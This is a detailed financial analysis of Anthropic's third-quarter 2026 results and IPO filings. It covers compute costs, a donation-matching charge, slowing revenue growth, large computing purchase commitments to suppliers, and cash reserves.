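Anthropic's operating profit lasted one quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, but its costs rose faster and it had an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic at first told potential shareholders only the favourable third-quarter results. At a private meeting on 14 October, it said that revenue was $16.8 billion and that it had made an adjusted profit, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The S-1 it published twelve days later covered only the period up to the end of June, and some people accused the company of hiding its latest results. Mowshowitz thought that 26 days after the end of the quarter was too soon to have accounts ready to the standard of an S-1. Anthropic included the third quarter in an amendment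 on 2 November, which supports his explanation.

### The filed results

Rijo gives the exact revenue and operating figures from the amendment, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the adjusted profit for the third quarter.

| $ million | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Change (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11,555 | 16,956 | +5,401 |
| Operating costs (derived) | 10,581 | 17,523 | +6,942 |
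| **Operating income** | **974** | **−567** | **−1,541** |
| Adjusted operating income | 2,235 | 2,463 | +228 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −4 points |

Operating costs rose by $1.29 for every additional dollar of revenue. Still, the accounts were better than early reports had suggested. Mowshowitz cites an 11 percent adjusted margin reported by Bloomberg, which would have meant an adjusted profit of about $1.85 billion. The adjusted profit in the filed accounts was about $0.6 billion higher, though Bloomberg's figure may have excluded different costs.

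The net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. That brought the net loss for the first nine months to $104 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion in compute costs under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

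### Compute cost per dollar of revenue

Anthropic reported in the amended S-1 that its compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, higher than a year earlier. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.945 billion for the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

| Step (derived) | Calculation | Result |
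|---|---|---|
| Compute, January–September 2025 | $14.4 billion ÷ 3.29 | $4.38 billion |
| Compute, January–September 2026 | $4.38 billion + $14.4 billion | $18.78 billion |
| Compute, July–September 2026 | $18.78 billion − $8.945 billion | $9.84 billion |
| Third-quarter cost per dollar of revenue | $9.84 billion ÷ $16.956 billion | 58 cents |

The first result matches the $4.381 billion that Sacra gives for 2025, and rounding in the $14.4 billion figure could change the last result by only about 0.3 cents.

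Compute expense rose by 77 percent in the third quarter while revenue rose by 47 percent, so compute cost 10 cents more per dollar of revenue than in the second quarter, though still 14 cents less than in the first. Each additional dollar of revenue came with 79 cents of additional compute expense, up from 32 cents in the second quarter.

If the cost had stayed at 48 cents, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion, even with the donation-matching charge.

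### Compute bought at short notice

About half of the quarter's compute spending, $5.0 billion of $9.84 billion, came under short-term commitments. Anthropic said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, explains that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. To get the lower price for the third quarter of 2026, it would have had to order between January and September 2025. Few boards would have approved such a large order then, since Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $787 million, less than a twelfth of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

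The $5.0 billion is the full cost of the short-term compute, and Anthropic would have paid most of it under a multi-year contract too. Deutscher describes it as a charge that Anthropic took because it had to pay a premium, but the premium is only the difference between the short-term and multi-year prices, which the company did not disclose.

A small premium would have been enough to cause the loss. The $567 million loss is 11.3 percent of $5.0 billion, so a price about 11 percent lower would have eliminated it. The table shows what Anthropic would have earned at its multi-year price for several possible premiums.

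| Short-term price above multi-year price (assumed) | Extra cost in the quarter (derived) | Operating income without it (derived) | Compute cost per dollar of revenue without it (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $0.6 billion | about zero | 55 cents |
| 25% | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | 52 cents |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | $1.1 billion | 48 cents |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion | 43 cents |

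"Significantly more" probably means more than 13 percent, so the premium was probably larger than the loss. A premium of 50 percent could explain the whole rise from 48 to 58 cents if Anthropic had bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, but it almost certainly bought some. Its third-quarter bill excluding short-term compute was about $4.8 billion, $0.7 billion less than its total second-quarter bill. Unless spending under multi-year contracts fell between the quarters, at least $0.7 billion of the second-quarter bill was for short-term compute.

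SpaceX may be Anthropic's largest short-term supplier, although it is unclear whether Anthropic classes the contract, which SpaceX can end on 90 days' notice, as short-term. At the full fee of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic owed SpaceX $3.75 billion for the third quarter, up from less than $2.5 billion in the second, when the fee was lower. The increase of more than $1.25 billion was over twice the operating loss. Zitron argued that the SpaceX discount made the second quarter look better than it was. His argument therefore seems stronger as a warning about the third quarter, although the larger payment also bought more capacity.

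Anthropic could have avoided the expense of short-term compute by turning customers away. If partners take 7 cents of each dollar of revenue, buying none would have left it better off for the quarter only if it had lost less than about $5.4 billion of revenue, which is how much revenue grew. It would also have had less compute than in the second quarter, when it was already limiting customers' use. So the purchase may have roughly paid for itself within the quarter, and it kept customers from trying a competitor.

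Amodei's rule that underestimating demand leads to a profit holds only while a company cannot get more capacity. Once a supplier offers some at a high price, the company has to choose between keeping its margin and keeping its customers, and Anthropic chose to keep its customers. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure as that comes into service.

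### The donation-matching charge

Without the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.43 billion, or 8.5 percent of revenue. That is more than its operating profit in the second quarter, at almost the same margin.

The charge for the donation match explains the change from profit to loss better than compute does, although Anthropic named it second. Adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, rose by $228 million between the two quarters, so the whole fall in operating income came from those excluded costs. They rose from about $1.26 billion to $3.03 billion. Subtracting the donation match leaves about $1.0 billion of share-based pay, slightly less than in the second quarter.

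The short-term compute explains why $5.4 billion of additional revenue added so little to profit. If Anthropic had kept its adjusted margin at the second quarter's level, it would have earned about $0.8 billion more and had an operating profit of about $250 million despite the donations.

The compute problem matters more for the future, because Anthropic will keep paying the premium for as long as it is short of capacity. The charitable charge is much harder to predict. It was only about $0.1 billion in the first half of the year, but the third-quarter charge equaled about $377,000 for each of the company's 5,300 employees. Employees may have made large gifts of shares before the listing, in which case the charge should shrink. But matching gifts of shares could also become more expensive once the shares are easy to value and sell.

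### How much growth slowed

Revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Some slowdown was inevitable. Another quarter of 144 percent growth would have required $28 billion of revenue, and four such quarters would multiply revenue by 35. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

Growth also slowed in dollars, so the larger base only partly explains the slowdown. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) made this point from the preliminary figures and argued that revenue had barely grown between July and September.

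The run-rates show when the slowdown happened. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that the run-rate was roughly $71 billion in late September and about $81 billion at the end of October.

| Period | Run-rate at start and end ($ billion) | Average growth per month (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 to May 2026 | 9 to 47 | about 39% |
| May to end of July | 47 to 65 | about 18% |
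| End of July to end of September | 65 to 71 | about 4.5% |
| October | 71 to 81 | about 14% |

Growth had already halved by midsummer, and August and September were by far the weakest months. Blodget was right that growth slowed, but "flattened" is too strong, because growth of 4.5 percent a month would still raise revenue by about 70 percent in a year.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Anthropic said that price reductions in new model versions and contractual discounts had lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47. Lower prices therefore explain very little of the fall in the growth rate from 144 percent. They explain more of the fall in revenue added per quarter, about $600 million of $1.4 billion, if there were no similar reductions in the second quarter.

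The $600 million is also slightly more than the operating loss. A price cut reduces revenue without reducing the cost of serving the same requests, so nearly all of the lost revenue comes out of profit. But customers probably used more tokens because they were cheaper, and Anthropic would have lost some of that business at the old prices.

Anthropic's accounts do not fit the more pessimistic view that token prices are falling faster than usage can make up for. If lower prices cost the company $0.6 billion and revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, higher usage and new subscriptions added about $6 billion, ten times the loss from lower prices. 赵, a reporter for the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, argues for the pessimistic view in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, citing an index in which Anthropic's token prices had reached a record low and Ramp data in which companies used more AI without spending more on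 it.

There is better evidence that competition grew stronger. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and its annualized revenue had grown 35 percent in the quarter by late August, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's revenue for the full third quarter grew by almost 50 percent, to $10 billion. It had been about $5.7 billion in the first quarter.

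| Revenue added over the previous quarter, $ billion (derived) | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Both companies | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic's share of the total | 87% | 62% |

Anthropic and OpenAI together added more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, but Anthropic's share of the new revenue shrank. This suggests that customers were still spending more on AI but giving more of the increase to OpenAI, whose enterprise business doubled in the quarter. The comparison is imperfect because the companies count partner sales differently and OpenAI also earns a great deal from consumers.

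Deutscher also mentions Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which outperforms Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks. Google released it on 28 October, so it cannot have affected the third quarter, though it may affect the fourth.

The reception of Anthropic's own models is partly the same explanation, since customers judge a model against the alternatives. Mowshowitz mentions that Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 were unpopular and that Fable had problems with data retention, or how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, which Willison reproduces, gives this account mixed support. Opus 4.8 took 28 percent of the spending, far more than any other model, so any dislike of it had not driven most customers away. Opus 4.7 took only 1.7 percent, less than the 6.9 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but most people who left Opus 4.6 had probably moved straight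 to 4.8.

The evidence on Fable is clearer. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, but it accounted for only 8 percent of the spending. Because it cost twice as much per token as Opus, its share of tokens would have been even smaller. Willison thinks the price deterred customers. The data retention terms may also have deterred companies with strict rules about confidential material, and Ramp's figures can't be used to separate the two effects.

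Claude Code's growth also slowed, by one outside estimate. 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* (2026), from a Taiwanese financial news site, put Claude Code's annualized revenue at about $15.1 billion on 10 August and its recent growth at 5.2 percent, after a nearly sixfold rise earlier in the year. It reported that developers were unhappy about usage limits and an invisible watermark Anthropic had begun adding to AI-generated content, and that OpenAI's Codex was catching up quickly. If the estimate is right, Claude Code's share of Anthropic's run-rate rose from 18 percent in February to about 23 percent, so it is unlikely that Claude Code alone held the company back.

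Holidays could explain the weak August, when many programmers are away, and the faster growth in October is consistent with this. But OpenAI's revenue grew much faster that summer than in the spring, so holidays cannot have been the main cause unless they affected Anthropic's customers far more than OpenAI's. They may have affected them somewhat more, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses.

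Saturation would be the most serious explanation, because it would mean the customers most eager for AI had already bought as much as they wanted. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites Ramp data from more than 85,000 US businesses in which spending by the heaviest users peaked in July. These users matter a great deal to Anthropic, but the top 1 percent of Ramp's sample is only about 850 businesses, and the data may again miss purchases through cloud providers.

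The growth in large customers is weaker evidence against saturation than it seems. Anthropic told investors in the summer that 6,000 customers spent at least $100,000 a year, and it reported more than 11,900 at the end of September. The later count uses twelve months of revenue, so it can keep rising after customers stop increasing their spending. For example, a company that began spending a steady $10,000 a month in January would reach $100,000 in October.

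October's growth of 14 percent is better evidence, because a market that had reached its limit in July would be unlikely to grow that much in one month. The slowdown most likely happened because competitors' models improved while several of Anthropic's models disappointed customers or cost too much. Lower prices and the summer probably made a smaller difference.

### October and the fourth quarter

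The latest figure Anthropic has published is the $81 billion run-rate in the second amendment to its S-1, of 10 November. The company gave no forecast for the fourth quarter. According to Ehsan, it warned investors that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply, and that holidays can affect the figure.

Labor Day, a US public holiday, may have exaggerated October's growth. Because of it, the 28 days to 30 September had 19 US working days, compared with 20 in the 28 days to 31 October. But even if nobody had used Claude on Labor Day, this would explain only about 5 percentage points of the 14 percent growth.

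The table uses the run-rates to make a rough estimate of fourth-quarter revenue. Each run-rate covers about a month of sales, so it can be used to estimate revenue for that month. For July, August and September, this method gives $17.1 billion, within about 1 percent of the filed revenue.

| Monthly growth in November and December (assumed) | Run-rate in December (derived) | Fourth-quarter revenue (derived) | Growth over the third quarter (derived) |
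|---|---|---|---|
| None | $81 billion | $20.4 billion | 20% |
| 4.5%, as in August and September | $88 billion | $21.3 billion | 26% |
| 14%, as in October | $105 billion | $23.4 billion | 38% |

Quarterly percentage growth would therefore slow again even if October's pace continued to the end of the year. But the fastest case would add $6.5 billion, more than the third quarter did.

Before the October investor meeting, people familiar with Anthropic's plans expected it to pass $100 billion by the end of 2026, according to a CNBC report cited in 赵's *报道：Anthropic今天将公布Q3财务数据*. This figure must be a revenue run-rate, since revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion. To reach it from a run-rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would have to grow by about 11 percent a month in November and December, slower than in October but more than twice as fast as in late summer.

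An operating profit in the fourth quarter is plausible. On $21.3 billion of revenue, an adjusted margin of 15 percent would produce an adjusted profit of about $3.2 billion. If stock compensation stayed at about $1.0 billion, the operating profit would be about $2.2 billion, enough to offset the $1.26 billion operating loss for the first nine months. Another $2.0 billion donation charge would put the full year back into loss. A jump in stock compensation could do the same if some employees' awards vest only once the company is public, as they do at many start-ups. Compute may also cost more, because payments under Anthropic's contract with Microsoft were due to begin in November.

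## The computing contracts that future revenue must cover

The Microsoft contract is a small part of what Anthropic has promised to pay for computing. In its amended S-1, the company put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Most of this money has not yet been recorded as an expense, because it is for capacity that Anthropic will buy or lease in the future.

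About $447.5 billion of the payments falls due by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed dollar amount. Most of that is for computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031.

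Anthropic made most of these commitments in 2026, while its revenue was multiplying. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic's minimum purchases under signed contracts had reached about $265.6 billion, nearly five times the $54.6 billion of six months earlier. Leases signed but not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion over the same period. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion.

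### The main suppliers

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms below for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives those for SpaceX. Forlini gives the total for equipment leases. Cape Fear Advisors gives the Lambda figure, and its later article, *Adding it Up* (2026), gives the Akamai figure.

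| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
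| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom and possibly others, chip leases | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five years | Not reported |
| Lambda | At least $34.9 billion | Not reported | That amount lapses if Lambda fails to secure its site |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Not reported | Not reported |

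The rows do not add up to $895.4 billion because the SpaceX figure is a maximum and the list leaves out smaller suppliers and long-term building leases. The amounts change quickly. Rijo noted that Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the S-1 and its amendment.

SpaceX is the most expensive supplier for now. It reported that one unnamed customer paid it $5,028 million in the third quarter, more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Anthropic's short-term compute cost about the same amount that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors points out the match but adds that neither company confirms the connection. The fee will be about $3.1 billion a month from December, when Anthropic expects SpaceX to have delivered all the capacity. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its computing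 in the third quarter.

### What "non-cancellable" means

A company with a non-cancellable contract has to pay the agreed minimum even if it uses less. Suppose a company commits to buying at least $100 million of computing in a year and expects that to support $200 million of revenue. Demand is lower than expected, so it uses only $60 million of computing and brings in $120 million of revenue. It still has to pay the other $40 million, known as a true-up in the Google and Amazon contracts. Its compute cost is 83 cents per dollar of revenue instead of the expected 50.

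Anthropic starts paying for capacity only when the supplier delivers it, and Microsoft told its investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving late. Zinner also points out that a minimum gives the supplier a right to payment but does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

The best-known estimate of the computing commitments Anthropic cannot cancel is $441 billion. Tully, writing in Fortune, added up seven contracts in the October S-1 and got $630 billion, about 70 percent of which Anthropic could not cancel.

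Anthropic had left its own total blank in the October filing, so Fortune published other totals within a day of this one. Forlini added the estimated TPU payments to $417 billion of other compute deals and got $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. That count includes the full SpaceX amount, most of which Anthropic could avoid by giving notice.

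The November amendment makes all of these out of date. In it, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was subject to termination rights or unmet conditions. Subtracting that leaves about $682 billion, the closest current equivalent of Tully's $441 billion, although some contracts may be classified differently in the two figures.

Some of the conditions are a risk to Anthropic. Nscale, a data center company, must raise the money to build what it has promised, and Lambda needs a site. If either fails, Anthropic owes that company nothing but gets no computing from it. Anthropic expects to pay all but $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion after September 2027. SpaceX, however, could give notice in January and withdraw some of its capacity by early April. Anthropic could therefore lose its most expensive capacity before the cheaper replacement exists.

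### Anthropic Direct

Until recently, Anthropic mostly rented ready-to-use computing capacity from cloud companies that owned the chips. Under a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, partners find the site and power, then construct and operate the building, while Anthropic leases or buys the chips inside. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects this approach to provide a growing share of its computing, partly because its cloud suppliers also compete with it and could keep scarce capacity for themselves.

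The first of these data centers opened in 2026. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that its asset management arm will own with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Theseus will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic.

Anthropic says its strategy is to secure buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are the chips). Chips and other equipment make up about 80 percent of a data center's cost, so Anthropic would commit to about $2 billion of a $10 billion data center first and decide on the other $8 billion when it knows more about demand. This reduces the risk of ordering too much, which Amodei had described as potentially fatal.

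Some of the power and data center agreements run for 20 years, with annual price increases and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic must cover, according to Global Data Center Hub. The Broadcom chip leases run for five years, so a building leased for 20 will need about four sets of chips. Anthropic will owe the rent even if it can't afford the fourth set.

When the company buys chips, it deducts their price from operating income gradually, as depreciation over the years it expects to use them. In this invented example, the company earns $300 million a year from the same computing in each case.

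| Invented company, $ million | Rents finished capacity | Buys chips, used for five years | Buys chips, used for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending at the start | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Yearly fee to the cloud company | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Yearly cost of building, power and operation | in the fee | 40 | 40 |
| Yearly depreciation | 0 | 100 | 167 |
| **Yearly expense in operating income** | **180** | **140** | **207** |
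| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 60 cents | 47 cents | 69 cents |

Buying chips costs less than renting them if they stay useful for five years, but more if better ones replace them after three. A cloud company that owns the chips carries some of that risk and charges for it. Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from the change but has not published the unit costs that outsiders would need to check this.

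Operating income can also make buying look cheaper than it is, because it leaves out interest. If the invented company borrowed the $500 million at 9 percent, it would pay $45 million of interest in the first year. Its full cost would be $185 million, slightly more than the cloud fee, but only $140 million would reduce operating income. Operating income could also leave out the interest on leases that US accounting rules treat like a purchase. If Anthropic's chip leases are of that kind, operating income will exclude some of its computing cost, and the company will look more efficient even if it pays as much as before.

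Little of this has affected the results so far, because capital spending was tiny in the first half of 2026. Anthropic expects it to rise.

### How much revenue the contracts require

Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in its profitable second quarter and 58 cents in the third. Dividing a year's compute payments by either ratio gives the revenue needed that year to keep compute at the same share of revenue. At the second-quarter ratio, for example, $48 million in payments would require $100 million in revenue.

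The table compares the required revenue with $67.8 billion, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Payments are spread evenly within each period, and the third row is based on the assumption that Anthropic pays three-quarters of the estimated $150 billion to $175 billion by the end of 2030.

| Period | Payments per year ($ billion, derived) | Revenue needed at 48 cents ($ billion, derived) | Revenue needed at 58 cents ($ billion, derived) | Multiple of annualized third-quarter revenue |
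|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70 | 145 | 120 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 116 | 242 | 200 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| The same period, with the estimated payments | 154 | 320 | 265 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 30 | 62 | 51 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

The higher ratio requires less revenue because more of each dollar goes to compute, leaving 42 cents instead of 52 for salaries, partners and everything else. Anthropic had an operating loss at that ratio, though its donation-matching charge was also unusually large at the time.

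If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the $69.8 billion due in the next twelve months would slightly exceed its revenue for that period. To reach $120 billion to $145 billion over those months, revenue would have to grow 24 to 33 percent every quarter. It grew 47 percent in the third quarter, and October's run-rate pointed to fourth-quarter growth of 20 to 38 percent. The target is realistic, but Anthropic would have to sustain a pace that few companies of its size have managed.

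Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue for the same four quarters under two growth assumptions. If growth keeps slowing as steeply as it did in the third quarter, revenue would total $81.7 billion, and the payments would equal 85% of it. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's pace, it would total $193.6 billion, and the payments would equal 36%. The lower projection already looks too pessimistic, because revenue would nearly reach it even by staying at October's run-rate of $81 billion.

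The $69.8 billion may understate what Anthropic will owe. Cape Fear Advisors attributes $45.8 billion of it to long-term suppliers and $4.3 billion to conditional or terminable contracts. The remaining $19.7 billion is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave notice as early as possible. If the total includes only that minimum, keeping all of SpaceX's capacity until the end of September 2027 would add roughly $14 billion.

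The figures for the later periods are less certain and could be too high or too low. If the whole conditional amount fell due before 2031 and Anthropic paid none of it after September 2027, its remaining payments would average about $52 billion a year. That would require only $89 billion to $108 billion of revenue, but Anthropic would have far less computing to sell. The 2031 to 2045 row is low only because Anthropic has not yet signed most of the contracts it will need by then.

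Anthropic will probably sign more contracts well before 2031. Peterson (2026), an investment researcher, estimated from the deals announced by September that Anthropic's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Dylan Patel put the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, so 30 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $450 billion a year. That is two to four times the average in the table, so either Peterson's total includes capacity that Anthropic isn't firmly committed to take, or its compute costs at the end of the decade will be much higher than the signed contracts suggest.

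### Suppliers that are also investors and resellers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell computing to Anthropic, own part of the company, resell its models to their cloud customers and use Claude themselves. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and lends it the money to pay the rent on them. GIC says it co-led the May funding round, and it will be one of Anthropic's landlords through Theseus. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested in that round.

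Anthropic's computing contracts often come with investments from its suppliers. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind.

Such deals can make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the supplier's computing. The supplier reports $10 billion more revenue. If the investment also raised the AI company's valuation, the supplier reports a gain on its stake too. Both companies appear to be growing even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

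One reply is to compare the suppliers' money with the bills.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment ($ billion) | Investment or financing agreed since November 2025 ($ billion) | Financing as a share of the commitment (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | 10 invested, up to 20 more | up to 25% |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 5 invested, up to 15 more | up to 18% |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | up to 5 | up to 11% |
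| Broadcom | up to 125.2 | up to 42 | about a third or more |

Anthropic would have to find most of the money elsewhere even if its suppliers provided everything they have offered. It did not need their investments to pay the suppliers' bills in the first nine months of 2026, because customers paid for $33.2 billion of services and operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Reselling is also not circular when the final customer is an outside company, but Anthropic does not disclose how much of its revenue comes from its suppliers' own use of Claude.

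The reply is convincing for 2026 but less so for a bad year, because much of the promised money depends on things going well. Google can defer part of its $20 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need the money most. The targets are redacted in the published contracts. Google can also reduce the total by up to $10 billion by buying shares in the public offering instead. Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in stages as computing capacity arrives.

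Broadcom's $42 billion is more dependable but expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can use it only to pay the rent on Broadcom's chips. The interest rate is 9 percent, or 13 percent while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic financed $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

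These investments give the suppliers less control than their size suggests. Anthropic says its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Its agreements also cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, though each investor can waive its own cap. The suppliers' influence comes more from the computing they provide, which Anthropic could not quickly replace.

Outsiders have trouble tracing these contracts. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Akamai, for instance, reported its contract with Anthropic, but Akamai does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus. Some of the debt that finances the computing is also on other companies' books. Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate company that bought Google chips to lease to Anthropic. That company owes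 about $35 billion, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

### The money available

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. The total of about $147 billion was 2.1 times the payments due in the following year.

The share sale in November added to this. Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share* (2026), but demand was so strong that about 980 million were sold at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Some reports give higher totals because they include private share sales. Anthropic may have received less than $81.3 billion, because the S-1 allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their own shares in the offering and the banks take a fee.

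If Anthropic received the full amount, it could draw on about $228 billion. The table shows how long that money would last if revenue stayed at its October run-rate and costs other than compute continued at their third-quarter pace. Those costs exclude pay in shares and charitable charges.

| $ billion a year (derived) | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
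| Revenue | 81 | 81 |
| Payments under the computing contracts | −70 | −116 |
| Other costs | −19 | −19 |
| **Shortfall** | **−7** | **−54** |

The shortfalls add up to about $182 billion by the end of 2030, so Anthropic would have just enough to pay its bills until then without any growth. Without the share sale, it would run out of money during 2030. The test is rough because it ignores interest and assumes that Anthropic buys no computing beyond its existing commitments and keeps its customers after it stops growing. If revenue fell, the money would run out sooner. Even so, the contracts do not threaten Anthropic's survival in 2027, but they could from 2028 to 2030, when the payments are much larger and Anthropic will have spent part of its reserves.

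### Whether growth will cover the bills

Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the October filing, and concluded that Anthropic "will need more", since the company had spent very little of the money it had raised and its main problem had been too little computing. Williams thinks that Anthropic will "easily" pay for its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially. Revenue growth over the past year supports both views. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times its level a year earlier, and according to the table above, it must grow about threefold to fivefold by the end of the decade.

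Kahn emphasizes that Anthropic has promised to buy computing for years, while most of its customers can leave at any time. The $13.8 billion of services that customers had signed up for by September would cover only a fifth of the next year's computing payments. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to a fixed minimum over several years, which would reduce this mismatch. In the S-1, it told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, and that it expected its growth rate to decline.

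Those two statements are compatible, because revenue can grow more slowly each quarter and still triple in four years, which takes only about 32 percent growth a year. The pessimistic case therefore requires demand to level off, which Williams also considers possible, or prices to fall faster than usage rises. Neither had happened by October, but a company's ability to cover its bills in 2029 will depend on its prices and customers that year.

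Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, and closed that day at just over $97. An observer quoted by CBS News attributed the swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about the company's future profits. Worries about AI also helped push the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows that day, according to a Guardian report cited in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

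Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei in October to warn that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. The contracts partly support that concern. The minimum that Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon equals about 19 percent of the $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September, by Sean's calculation. Developers and chip lessors have also borrowed money, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders would lose money along with its shareholders.
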